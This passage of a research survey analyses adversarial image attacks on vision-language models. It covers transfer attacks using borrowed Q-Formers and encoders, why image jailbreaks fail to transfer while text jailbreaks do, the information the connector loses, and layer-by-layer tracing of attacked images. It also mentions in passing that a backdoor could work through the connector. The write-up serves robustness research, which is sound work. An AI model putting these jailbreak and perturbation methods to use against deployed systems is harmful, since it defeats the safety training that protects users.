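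Zhang and colleagues found that a substitute Q-Former improves attacks on InstructBLIP by a few points. Cao and colleagues tried one on models that have no Q-Former. They took a Q-Former after its first training stage, before it was fitted to a language model, and attached it to the target's encoder. Within a budget of 8/255, the attack pulls the Q-Former's outputs towards a chosen caption and also aligns the encoder's own output with that caption. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images for which the target produced the intended description.

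| Target | Connector | Best attack without a Q-Former | With borrowed Q-Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 74.5 | 87.4 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 68.7 | 75.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 74.8 | 87.2 |
| LLaVA | no Q-Former | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | no Q-Former | 34.2 | 40.4 |

The borrowed Q-Former probably helps against the two LLaVA models because it learned in training which image features go with which words, and this guides the search towards changes that would affect any language model. This explanation fits the finding that the most effective of the Q-Former's three loss terms is the one that rewards generating the target caption. The gains on the LLaVA models can't come from imitating the target's connector, which has a different design. The gains on the first three models may be larger because of the shared connector design, but those models also share an encoder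 that the LLaVA models lack.

Cao and colleagues attribute the improved transfer to stopping after the first stage. They don't compare this with a Q-Former that has been through both stages, so that part of their explanation is untested.

The attack is described as black-box, but for the open models the attacker has the same encoder the target uses. The encoders in GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, the commercial models tested, are not public. A version of the attack that changes the answer to one question while leaving other answers intact succeeded 86% of the time on InstructBLIP, but at most 17% on GPT-4 and 11% on Gemini. JPEG compression cut the success rate on InstructBLIP to 21%.

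In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues computed attacks on one CLIP model and tested them only on models with other encoders, so the attacker did not have the target's encoder. The perturbation budget was 16/255. GPT-4o rated how well each caption matched the reference captions, from 0 to 100. The attacks lowered the score from 80.5 to 26.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 84.5 to 42.1 for GPT-5. The best earlier attack had lowered the Qwen model's score to 47.2.

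The attack has two main parts. One suppresses the most distinctive features in the middle layers of the CLIP encoder. The other uses a stand-in connector, a matrix that maps CLIP's image and caption embeddings into a smaller space chosen to keep as much of their shared information as possible. The attack pushes the image away from its caption in that space.

Li and colleagues present the stand-in as a simulation of the target's connector, but the resemblance is loose. The stand-in works on CLIP's summary vector and was trained without a language model. They also trained it on the same COCO split from which they drew the test images. The study shows that an attacker can do serious damage without knowing either the encoder or the connector. However, Li and colleagues never test the attack with only the stand-in removed, so the improvement over earlier attacks could come mostly from the feature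 suppression.

### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images end to end on 30 models, one at a time, and then on groups of eight. They used more than 40 models in total, including the targets on which they tested the images. Most came from the Prismatic suite, whose models differ in encoder, language model and training data. Each image jailbroke every model it was optimised on but hardly any others, even when the target had the same encoder or the same language model.

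This seems to conflict with the success of encoder-only attacks, but the goals are different. Suppose an attacker makes the encoder's output for an image x′ match its output for an ordinary photograph t. Then, for every connector C and language model LM,

LM([C(E(x′)); emb(q)]) = LM([C(E(t)); emb(q)])

The target's connector already handles t correctly, so the attacker doesn't need to know how it works. Ruining a caption is easier still, since almost any large change is enough. But no ordinary photograph makes a model comply with harmful requests in general, so the attacker has to search for an input through a particular connector and language model, and the input they find may work only on that pair.

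The few attacks that partly transferred support this. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models with the same encoder, language model and initial connector weights, but partly different training data. A jailbreak optimised on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Attacking eight near-copies at once produced a jailbreak that was almost fully successful on a ninth.

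The exception was a target trained in two stages, the first of which trained only the connector. No jailbreak transferred to it from the otherwise identical one-stage models, even from all eight together. Because the first stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point, Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that how image features enter the language model is critical for transfer. But the language model then trains alongside a different connector, so its final weights differ too. The researchers also offer an explanation that doesn't involve the connector: an image has so many adjustable pixels that even eight models may constrain the search too little to produce a jailbreak that works generally.

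Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failure by geometry. Imagine two models that compute the same function, except that the second represents everything in rotated coordinates, related to the first model's by a matrix Q. Changing the input harms both equally. But suppose the attacker adds a change δ to an internal vector of the first model. The harm there is w · δ, where w is the direction to which the output responds. The same δ in the second model does harm w · (Qδ). For the attacker's best choice of δ, the share of the harm that carries over is

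R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation of vectors with H numbers, R averages zero and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). With H = 4,096, that is 0.012, so only about 1% of the effect survives, and half the time it has the wrong sign.

On this account, language models share text as an input, while an image acts more like a change to a model's internal vectors. To test this, Gupta and colleagues optimised text jailbreaks on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100% and seemed to depend on the language model's family, with little sign that the vision parts mattered. Jailbreaks can therefore transfer between these models through text but not through images.

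They then compared how different models represent 100 small photographs. Right after the connector, no two models had similar vectors, but by the language model's last layer, models built on the same language model had similar vectors again. They also bypassed the encoder and connector and optimised changes directly on the vectors that enter the language model, and these changes did transfer.

The last two results seem to conflict. If transfer requires similar vectors, changes made right after the connector, where no two models match, should have failed to transfer. The explanation may be that, in the formula, the harm depends on w, the language model's sensitivity, and not on where the image vectors lie. Two models built on the same language model could then respond to δ in nearly the same way even though their connectors map the photograph to different vectors. An image jailbreak would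 still fail to transfer because the second connector turns the same pixels into a different δ. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the connector blocks transfer, but a direct test would replace only the connector and leave the encoder and language model unchanged.

If they are right, differences between connectors protect models against jailbreaks built on other models. This protection disappears once the attacker has the target model's weights, or those of enough closely related models.

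### Does the connector add anything?

The success of encoder-only attacks shows that an attacker need not know the connector. The connector may still affect the result, because every attacked image passes through the target's own connector, which may enlarge or reduce the disturbance. This effect is hard to judge from success rates of 93% to 99.8%, since even a connector that doubled the disturbance could hardly raise them.

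A better test is to give the same encoder-attacked images to models that share an encoder but have different connectors. Mei and colleagues came close to this when they attacked the CLIP encoder of both LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo, an open reimplementation of Flamingo with a perceiver resampler. At 2/255, each model kept about 9% of its COCO caption score. On VQA v2, OpenFlamingo kept 70% of its score and LLaVA 58%, although OpenFlamingo's clean score is so low (48.5) that much of what remains may be guesses from the question alone. These results give no sign that a connector that compresses the image features makes an encoder attack worse.

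Li and colleagues' targets include three models with encoders derived from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. MiniCPM-o, which has a resampler, kept 38% of its caption score under attack. Of the two with MLP connectors, Phi-4-Multimodal kept 36% and LLaVA-OneVision kept 52%. The type of connector therefore doesn't predict the damage among these three, though they also have different language models and their developers each trained the encoder further.

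In the InternVL3 family, models with a 6-billion-parameter encoder withstood the attack better than those with a 300-million-parameter encoder. The models with the larger encoder also have larger language models, but going from 3 to 72 billion parameters made little difference in the Qwen2.5-VL family, where all models use the same encoder design. For this kind of attack, the encoder seems to matter more than the connector's type or the language model's size.

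## What the connector does to image information

Researchers can test a connector by measuring how much an attack harms the model's answers, as in the work described so far, or by comparing the connector's input with its output on ordinary images. The comparison matters because the language model can't recover a detail that the connector has dropped. Connectors rearrange image information heavily, but it is much harder to establish how much of it they lose.

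### Neighbours and reconstruction

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues used two measures. The overlap ratio records whether images that are close together before the connector are still close together after it. For an image x in a collection, let N_E(x, k) be the k images with the nearest encoder outputs, and N_C(x, k) the k images with the nearest connector outputs. Then

R(x, k) = |N_E(x, k) ∩ N_C(x, k)| / k

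Suppose k is 3, and the nearest neighbours of a cat photograph are images A, B and C before the connector but A, B and D after it. Two of the three neighbours remain, so the ratio is 2/3. The connector's score is the average of this ratio over all the images. A score of 1 means that every image keeps all its neighbours.

The reconstruction loss measures how well one can work backwards. For each model, Li and colleagues trained a separate network f to predict the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. The loss for patch p is

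loss(x, p) = ‖E(x)ₚ − f(C(E(x)))ₚ‖²

Since every patch has its own loss, it is possible to map where in a picture the recovery fails.

The two measures can give opposite results. For example, the toy connector multiplies the x-coordinate by 4 and halves the y-coordinate, and an image at (1, 1) has two neighbours, A at (1.2, 1) and B at (1, 1.5). Before the connector, A is nearer, at a distance of 0.2 compared with 0.5 for B. Afterwards, the distances are 0.8 for A and 0.25 for B, so B is nearer and the overlap for k = 1 is zero. But no information is lost, because dividing x by 4 and doubling y restores every vector exactly.

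On images from three question-answering benchmarks, with k set to 10, 50 and 100, the average overlap stayed below 0.62 for every model. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of the neighbours. Qwen2.5-VL lost about 90% of them. (A random reshuffle of 10,000 images would lose 99% at k = 100, so some of the old arrangement survives.)

Li and colleagues tested whether the new arrangement was worse by retrieving bird photographs from CUB, a dataset covering 200 species. Recall at 1 is the percentage of photographs whose nearest neighbour shows the same species, and recall at 5 is the percentage with at least one match among the five nearest.

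| Model | Neighbours kept on CUB | Recall at 1, before → after connector | Recall at 5, before → after connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 8.34 → 6.16 | 21.82 → 17.22 |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 13.10 → 10.87 | 30.81 → 25.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 4.23 → 10.65 | 11.74 → 26.44 |

Qwen2.5-VL's connector changes the neighbours most and is the only one that improves retrieval. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's developers continued to train the encoder along with the rest of the model, while LLaVA's connector has to use the output of a frozen encoder. Whatever the cause, a low overlap is at most a reason to look for lost information, not evidence that any was lost.

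### How much is lost?

The average reconstruction loss on COCO photographs was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. This order is plausible because LLaVA's connector outputs more numbers than it receives, so it has room to keep all the information, while the other two output fewer.

The size of the losses is less trustworthy. Li and colleagues normalised the vectors by the dataset's mean and standard deviation. If the loss is an average over the entries of each vector, as its size suggests, a network that always output the average vector would have a loss of about 1. The network for Qwen2.5-VL did no better than that, so it may have failed to learn. The networks also differed in design, with a small MLP for LLaVA and large transformers for the other two. When Li and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA, its loss on other images rose from about 0.05 to 0.23, even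 though the connector was the same. They acknowledge that they can't separate what the connector loses from what the reconstruction network fails to learn.

Comparing images within one model avoids part of this problem. Idefics2's captions scored 40.84 on CIDEr for the quarter of COCO images with the highest loss and 66.13 for the quarter with the lowest. For LLaVA, the scores were 73.98 and 86.96. However, the rank correlations between loss and caption quality were weak, at −0.21 for Idefics2 and −0.08 for LLaVA, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no correlation. A cluttered photograph could also be hard to reconstruct and hard to caption without one difficulty causing the other.

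A test on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, gives stronger evidence. Annotators marked the region containing the answer. LLaVA's accuracy was lower when the loss was high inside that region but slightly higher when the loss was high elsewhere, a pattern that general clutter wouldn't produce. In one example, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a picture, and patches covering that number were among the ten with the highest loss. For Idefics2, high loss anywhere in the image went with lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL again showed no clear relationship.

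Both measures provide little evidence about attacks because all the images were clean. A connector that copied its input unchanged would score perfectly on both, but it would also pass on every disturbance an attacker created. Deleting the directions an attacker uses would lose information but make the model more robust. An overlap test for attacks would check whether a perturbed image's nearest neighbour is still its clean original, both before and after the connector.

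### Reading a visual token

A different approach is to interpret individual visual tokens. The simplest method compares a token's vector with the language model's word embeddings and lists the closest words. The logit lens multiplies the vector by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word and lists the highest-scoring words. Both methods describe the token with isolated vocabulary entries, which may be fragments of words.

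Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, compared visual tokens with words in context instead. They ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored the internal vectors of the words at eight layers. Then they found the stored vectors closest to each visual token. For example, a token from a picture of a tall building might match "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, and the caption makes clear that the word means floors.

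The LatentLens study tested 15 models. Nine were built by joining three encoders to three language models and training only an MLP connector. The other six were released models, including LLaVA-1.5 and two Qwen models. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words closest to each token fitted the image, and its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on 1,020 examples. Averaged over all models and layers, GPT-5 found a fitting word for 68% of tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens.

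These percentages depend on a lenient standard, since a word also counted if it was only conceptually related to the patch or described something elsewhere in the picture. All three methods were held to the same standard, so the comparison between them is fair. The logit lens also has a handicap, visible on pictures of written text, because it can return the word likely to come next instead of the word shown. On a patch containing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" while the logit lens returned "potato".

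Individual models also vary widely around the average. Among the released models, LatentLens made 86% of tokens readable in Molmo-7B-D but only 33% to 35% in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Krojer and colleagues don't know why the larger models did worse, and they didn't test whether changing a readable token changes the model's answer.

Visual tokens fresh from the connector were usually closest to word vectors from the middle of the language model. Most matches came from layer 8 when the SigLIP encoder was paired with OLMo-7B, and from layer 16 when it was paired with Qwen2-7B. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". By the middle layers, a word's vector has absorbed its context, so the connector's output seems closer to a word in context than to a context-free word embedding. This would explain why comparing visual tokens with word embeddings works poorly. In GLM-5.2,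 Lee and colleagues found that the average visual token's highest cosine with any word embedding was 0.059, barely above the 0.057 for random vectors. A wide modality gap at the input, which may matter for refusals, is therefore compatible with visual tokens that carry clear meanings.

### Tokens that carry nothing

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, reached a similar conclusion about the middle layers with a different method. Their method, EmbedLens, is the same word-table lookup that gave Krojer and colleagues their 32%, but they counted a token only if it lay inside an object's bounding box and the object's exact label was among the closest words. Only about 2% of object tokens passed this test at the input, rising to about 10% after the seventh layer. The 2%, 32% and 68% figures measure different things, and none is the share of the image's information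 that gets through the connector.

Fan and colleagues also sorted LLaVA-1.5's tokens into three groups. Sink tokens are nearly identical for every image, and some of them draw a lot of the language model's attention. Dead tokens also vary little between images but draw little attention. Sink and dead tokens together make up about 40% of all tokens. The remaining alive tokens carry the information specific to each image.

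Removing the dead tokens, about 30% of the total, raised LLaVA's average score over four groups of benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. The dead tokens arise mostly upstream of the connector. They already differ from the other tokens in the last layers of the CLIP encoder, as do the sink tokens that originate there. A researcher who started at the connector's output could easily attribute the dead tokens to the connector by mistake.

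To see how much one token can hold, Fan and colleagues shrank single objects until each fitted into one patch. LLaVA recognised only six of the objects, but for five of those it also gave the right colour and count, so a single token can evidently hold several facts.

Researchers also found that visual tokens are vectors with much larger magnitudes than text tokens. Each layer of the language model adds its result to the existing vector, and the same addition changes a large vector proportionally less, so the early layers barely change visual tokens. Scaling the visual tokens down to a hundredth of their magnitude made the early layers change them more, but it also made the model worse at understanding images.

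When Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA with the visual tokens entering at layer 5, the average score rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.3, and the score on tasks that involve locating objects rose from 54.0 to 56.8. So the early layers do little for clean visual tokens and may even do harm. These experiments don't test whether the early layers help correct disturbed tokens.

### What sparse autoencoders add

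The methods above give each token a short list of words. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a vector into parts. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of them,

v ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ

with nearly all the weights zᵢ equal to zero. Researchers hope that each direction then stands for one recognisable concept.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the output of LLaVA-1.5's connector and another on layer 6 of the language model. The image regions that activated a concept at the connector's output still activated it at layer 6, along with additional patches. This suggests that visual detail survives the early layers, but Olson and colleagues looked only at example images and call the finding preliminary.

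*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) kept the encoder and the language model frozen and trained only a linear connector. It used autoencoders trained on text alone to analyze visual tokens inside the language model. The autoencoders described these tokens poorly in the early layers and better in the middle and later ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that the encoder's output doesn't suit the early layers.

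Krojer and colleagues' finding suggests a milder explanation. An autoencoder trained on layer 1 has learned how text is represented at that layer. If visual tokens enter the model resembling text from layer 8 or 16, the autoencoder will describe them badly even when their content is clear. But this can't be the full explanation, because *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement and found late agreement in two Gemma models but none at any depth in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

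The researchers then trained the connector with an added penalty for visual tokens that a text autoencoder couldn't reconstruct. Agreement now began at the first layer in every model. To check whether the concepts were right, they took the three strongest at each layer and asked another language model whether any of them described something visible in the image. With Gemma-2-2B and the DINOv2 encoder, the rate of correct matches roughly tripled. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell slightly for the smallest model but improved on most of them for LLaMA. The mismatch with text therefore comes largely from how developers train connectors, and they can reduce it without changing the encoder or the language model.

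A concept that researchers can read off a vector may still have no effect on the model's answer. To test this, Kravets and colleagues edited the visual tokens covering one object, for example by adding the direction for "dog" to the patches that showed a cat. They scored each edit from 0 to 2, where 2 means that the object changed in the model's description and the rest of the scene did not. Across 100 COCO images, the average score for replacing objects was 1.46 with the new connector and 0.06 with an ordinary one.

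That success depended on the encoder. With CLIP in place of DINOv2, the new connector scored 0.18, worse than the 0.38 for an ordinary connector with CLIP. The tokens that responded most strongly to an object lay inside its bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% with CLIP. CLIP spreads information about an object over tokens far from it, and a connector that adjusts each patch separately, as this one does, cannot move it back.

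Ordinary connectors also did badly when Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, tried to edit the image information inside LLaVA-NeXT. Directions taken from text worked no better than random ones, but directions computed from images, by subtracting the average vector for one kind of object from the average for another, worked well. When they shifted a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting.

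Visual concepts therefore have usable directions inside the language model, but with ordinary training these differ from the directions that text uses. (A backdoor could also act through a fixed direction in the connector's output.) Rajaram and colleagues add that concept directions are an unnatural basis for adversarial attacks on the image. If so, even a clear map of concepts would be a poor guide to the changes an attacker's search finds.

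### Where recognition happens

In an early study, *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) concluded that the language model does most of the recognising. They trained only the connector of LLaVA-1.5 on each of four specialised sets of images, then measured how well the whole model classified the images and how well a separate small classifier did so from the connector's output. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

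| Images | Whole model, before → after | Classifier on connector output, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 0.11 → 0.22 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Textures | 0.19 → 0.45 | 0.64 → 0.47 |
| Skin diseases | 0.07 → 0.29 | 0.31 → 0.22 |
| Humanitarian crises | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.60 |

The model improved on all four sets, while the classifier got 20% to 30% worse. Verma and colleagues infer that the language model identifies the specialised features, even though its weights are frozen, and that training the connector only helps it do so.

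The table also supports the reading that the connector's output already contained the information, but in a form that the language model couldn't use, and that training the connector improved the form. Before any extra training, the classifier scored 0.57 on leaf diseases, while the whole model scored 0.11. A classifier's score is also only a lower limit on what the vectors contain. For skin diseases, the trained model (0.29) beat the classifier (0.22), although it received the image only through those same vectors. So the drop in the classifier's score doesn't prove that the connector discarded any information.

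Work from October 2026 by Lee and colleagues, who trained only a connector for the frozen GLM-5.2, suggests the opposite. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about images, the model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. To find out where recognition happens, they took a photograph of a dog on grass and checked whether the dog's patches read as "dog" or "grass" at each layer. With the logit lens, "dog" began to outscore "grass" only in the middle layers, which would suggest that the language model does the recognising.

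But the logit lens treats every layer as if it were the last. Lee and colleagues therefore also used a Jacobian lens, which measures how much a small change in a vector at layer ℓ would change the final score of a word, averaged over a set of images:

v = E[∂(score of the word) / ∂h]

Here h is the token's vector at layer ℓ. The word's score for that token is v · h, which approximately accounts for the effect of the later layers. With this method, the readout was "dog" on the dog's patches from layer 12 of 78, and still "grass" on the grass patches. A control on photographs of cats showed that the logit lens can be misleading, since it scored "dog" above "cat" on the cats' patches until about layer 45.

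Editing the image tokens confirmed that these directions affect GLM's answers. When Lee and colleagues added the direction for "cat" to the tokens of dog images, the score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Adding random directions, or the word directions that the logit lens uses, changed the result in at most one trial. The same edits changed at most one answer in 12 for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which were joined to the same encoder by a connector of the same design. Those models also named the objects correctly, so a model evidently doesn't need early readable concepts to answer correctly. Size may not explain the difference, since the Qwen3 models also differ from GLM in family and training.

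Verma and colleagues' results and the GLM-5.2 results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Telling a dog from grass is easy and well covered by the data used to train connectors, whereas identifying leaf and skin diseases is neither. In both studies, the connector's output contains useful information, but the studies differ in how readily the language model can use it.

Further training of the GLM-5.2 connector supports this. Lee and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples of one visual task at a time. Its accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at matching points between two views of a scene, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at judging visual similarity. The encoder and the language model were frozen, so the encoder must already have been supplying the necessary information, and the connector was the bottleneck for these tasks. Counting improved only from 40.0% to 45.8%, which leaves open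 whether the encoder, the language model or the small training set was limiting it.

Overall performance still depends much on the language model. With the same encoder and connector design, MMMU-Pro scores rose from 31.9% with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 45.3% with the 14-billion-parameter version, while scores without images stayed about the same.

Lee and colleagues also tested a version built on GLM-5.3 with distorted images. With random noise at a standard deviation of 0.10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the model scored 63.2% on MMMU-Pro, compared with 62.9% on clean images. That noise typically changes each pixel by about 25/255, three times the usual limit for an attack. Noise ten times stronger cut accuracy by 21 points, to about the level the model reaches without an image. A connector trained between two frozen models can therefore tolerate substantial random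 noise, but this result doesn't show how a much smaller, deliberate change would affect the model.

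## Tracing a perturbed image from encoder to answer

Lee and colleagues' model tolerated large random changes to its images, but a much smaller deliberate change can ruin an answer. A researcher can find where this happens by following one attacked image through the whole model.

### Two runs and a swap

The researcher runs the model on the same question with the clean image and then with the attacked one, saving the vectors after every encoder block, the connector and every layer of the language model. Each vector in one run has a counterpart in the other, so the researcher can measure how far apart the runs are at every stage. *SmoothShift* (2026) plots this as cosine similarity, with separate curves for visual and text tokens. Separating them helps because the question's tokens start out identical in both runs, so any later difference in them must come from the image. As with the amplification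 ratio, the researcher should also record the vectors' lengths, which cosine similarity ignores. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that 28% of the matrices outside attention in LLaVA-1.5 shrink some direction more than a thousandfold.

These curves show where the runs differ, but not which differences change the answer. To test that, the researcher copies vectors from the clean run into the attacked run at one layer, lets the remaining layers run normally and checks whether the right answer returns. This is called activation patching. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which patches between safe and unsafe inputs, does it in both directions and at four strengths. For an attacked image, a patch of strength s turns each chosen vector into

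h = (1 − s) · h_attacked + s · h_clean

A convenient measure is the share of the damage that the patch repairs. Let m be the model's score for the right word minus its score for the wrong one. Then

recovery = (m_patched − m_attacked) / (m_clean − m_attacked)

Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 3 on the clean photograph and trails by 2 on the attacked one, a drop of 5. A patch that restores a lead of 2 reverses 4 of that drop, so its recovery is 4/5. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same two differences for four model families, but damages the visual tokens with random noise instead of an attack.

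The result depends on which vectors the researcher copies. Copying every vector at one layer, or all the image tokens at the language model's input, always restores the clean answer, so it can't show where the failure arises. Copying only the image tokens at later layers is more informative. This restores less of the clean answer at each later layer, because the text tokens have already absorbed more of the wrong content. A drop in recovery therefore shows the layer by which the error has spread from the image tokens to the text tokens.

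### Two hundred photographs and a coconut

*Corrupted but Correct*, by Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, traces attacked images through Qwen2.5-VL-7B without patching. The researchers tried to make the model caption each of 200 COCO photographs "A coconut." They allowed changes of up to 16/255 and ran PGD in two stages of 500 steps each. The first stage pulled the encoder's representation towards the target without a text prompt. The second continued the attack through the whole model with the captioning prompt.

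The second stage used teacher forcing, in which the attacker supplies the earlier words of the target caption and makes the next one more probable. The loss therefore measures how likely the model is to continue the caption once it has written "A", but the model may never begin that way by itself. Arokiaraj and colleagues report that the loss often fell close to zero while the model's own description hardly changed.

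They sorted the images into three groups:

- Susceptible (38 images): the encoder stage reached a loss below 0.5, and the model's description mentioned a coconut.
- In between (9 images): the encoder stage reached that loss, but the description did not mention a coconut.
- Resistant (153 images): the encoder stage did not reach that loss.

They then used the logit lens to track the rank of "coconut" among the 152,064 entries in the model's vocabulary, where 1 is the most probable. The table shows average ranks. The figures for resistant images come from a random sample of 50.

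| Group | Connector output, clean → attacked | Last layer, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 14,438 → 8,714 | 18,978 → 15,224 |
| In between | 12,532 → 10,258 | 20,404 → 17,172 |
| Resistant | 12,190 → 8,571 | 18,207 → 19,787 |

At the connector's output, the attack raises the rank of "coconut" by 5,724 places in susceptible images and 3,619 in resistant ones. By the last layer, the word is still 3,754 places higher in susceptible images but 1,580 places lower in resistant ones. The reversal happens around layers 15 to 18 of 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all images by a similar amount, and the language model then amplifies the corruption in some and suppresses it in others. If so, neither the encoder nor the connector determines whether an attack succeeds.

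### Does the language model determine the outcome?

The way the researchers formed the groups undermines this conclusion. An image counts as resistant because the encoder stage failed on it, so the groups already differ before the language model receives anything. Of the 47 images on which the encoder stage succeeded, 38 went on to produce the target word. Later parts of the model stopped the attack in only nine cases. (There is no matching success rate for the resistant images, because their definition doesn't depend on what the model wrote.)

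Those nine images are the best available test of the conclusion. The encoder stage worked on them, but the model still didn't mention a coconut. If suppression inside the language model protects an image, "coconut" should have moved away at the last layer. Instead it moved 3,232 places closer, nearly as far as in the susceptible images. The direction of the shift therefore matches the encoder stage's result rather than the final answer. Nine images is a small sample, but the study has no others of this kind.

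Calling the susceptible images "amplified" is also wrong, because their shift shrinks from 5,724 places to 3,754. The gap between susceptible and resistant images does grow, from 2,105 places to 5,334. This is the best evidence that the language model processes the two groups differently, but ranks are an uneven scale. Thousands of irrelevant words may have almost the same score, so a tiny change can move a word thousands of places, and this crowding may vary from layer to layer. A word must also rank at or near the top when the model writes it, so the average rank of 15,224 in images where the model mentions a coconut must come from other positions or steps.

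Some kinds of image were much easier to attack than others. Between 50% and 67% of trucks and trains were susceptible, but no birds or beds were. Simple image statistics such as texture barely predicted susceptibility; the strongest correlation was about −0.3. Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest that the language model has stronger priors about simple, typical scenes. But an image can be resistant only if the encoder stage fails on it, so the pattern may equally come from the encoder.

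They also trained a linear classifier on the connector's output to tell susceptible from resistant images. It scored 0.858 on attacked images and 0.630 on clean ones, where 0.5 is chance. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea of uniform corruption, because the groups would be distinguishable before the language model processes them. The researchers warn that the test is partly circular, since they defined the groups by a loss computed from the same representation. A successful classifier also doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines this difference between detectable information and information a model uses, in image models that count objects.

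Another result looks like a measurement error. The researchers put "A" at the start of the caption and recorded the rank of "coconut" as the next word. It was exactly 3,488 for all 200 images, clean and attacked. An identical rank is what one would expect if the image never entered the computation, because any information about the image should change the order of the 152,064 words at least a little between photographs. The researchers instead call the rank an architectural constant, a point at which the attack can't change the language model's predictions. That could explain why a photograph and its attacked version give the same rank, but not why photographs of a truck and a bird do.

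The reported loss supports the same conclusion. A word at rank 3,488 can have a probability of at most 1/3,488, because 3,487 other words are at least as probable. Its loss is therefore at least ln 3,488 ≈ 8.2. If the second token has that rank, the average loss over the caption's three tokens is at least 2.7. The reported average is near zero, so the loss and the rank can't come from the same computation. A quick check would be to repeat the rank measurement with a blank image. If the rank is still 3,488, the image isn't reaching the language model.

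Even without these problems, the evidence would be correlational and limited to one model and one target phrase. It doesn't establish that the language model determines the outcome, and the similar shifts at the connector's output don't rule out the encoder or the connector as a cause.

### How damaged are the visual tokens?

Measurements on LLaVA with its usual CLIP encoder suggest that much of the damage is present before the language model starts processing the image. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan compared the connector's outputs for clean and attacked images. The average cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added more random noise to the attacked images.

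If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.53, the difference between them is about 97% as long as either one. At a cosine of 0.71, it is still 76%. Yet noise raised the model's captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to about the level of models with adversarially trained encoders, and it hardly affected performance on clean images. The language model can evidently use visual tokens that remain quite far from the clean ones.

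Malik and colleagues suggest that an attack moves the image's features into an unstable region. Noise shifted the features of attacked images much further than those of clean ones, and back towards the clean version. In their most robust model, noise shifted both kinds of image's features equally, and the similarity stayed near 0.95 however much noise they added. That model has an adversarially trained encoder, but its connector and language model also learned from attacked images.

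Adding noise to the image remained effective when the attacker anticipated it by averaging the loss over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues say it does not protect against fully adaptive attackers, who know everything about the defence. *SmoothShift* also alters the image before the model processes it, and improves answers under eight attack methods in three model families. Altering the pixels can therefore undo much of the damage without changing the language model.

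Malik and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability propagates mainly through the encoder. The figures fit this, but the 0.53 was measured after the connector, so it reflects both parts. If the similarity at the encoder's output were 0.9, the connector would have caused most of the drop; if it were already about 0.5, the encoder would have. The 0.95 shows that a connector of this design need not magnify attacks, at least when it has been trained on them.

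Their transfer tests help to rule out the language model as the main source of the weakness. They built versions of LLaVA with different encoders, starting each from the same language model, Vicuna, and fine-tuning it separately. An attack with a budget of 8/255, computed on a version with the robust encoder AdvXL-H, lowered that version's COCO caption score from 108.4 to 44.1. The same images lowered the CLIP version's score only from 126.5 to 111.8, although attacking that version directly lowers it to 2.0. An attack that mainly exploited Vicuna should have transferred better. However, each version also has its own connector, so this comparison can't separate the connector's effect from the encoder's.

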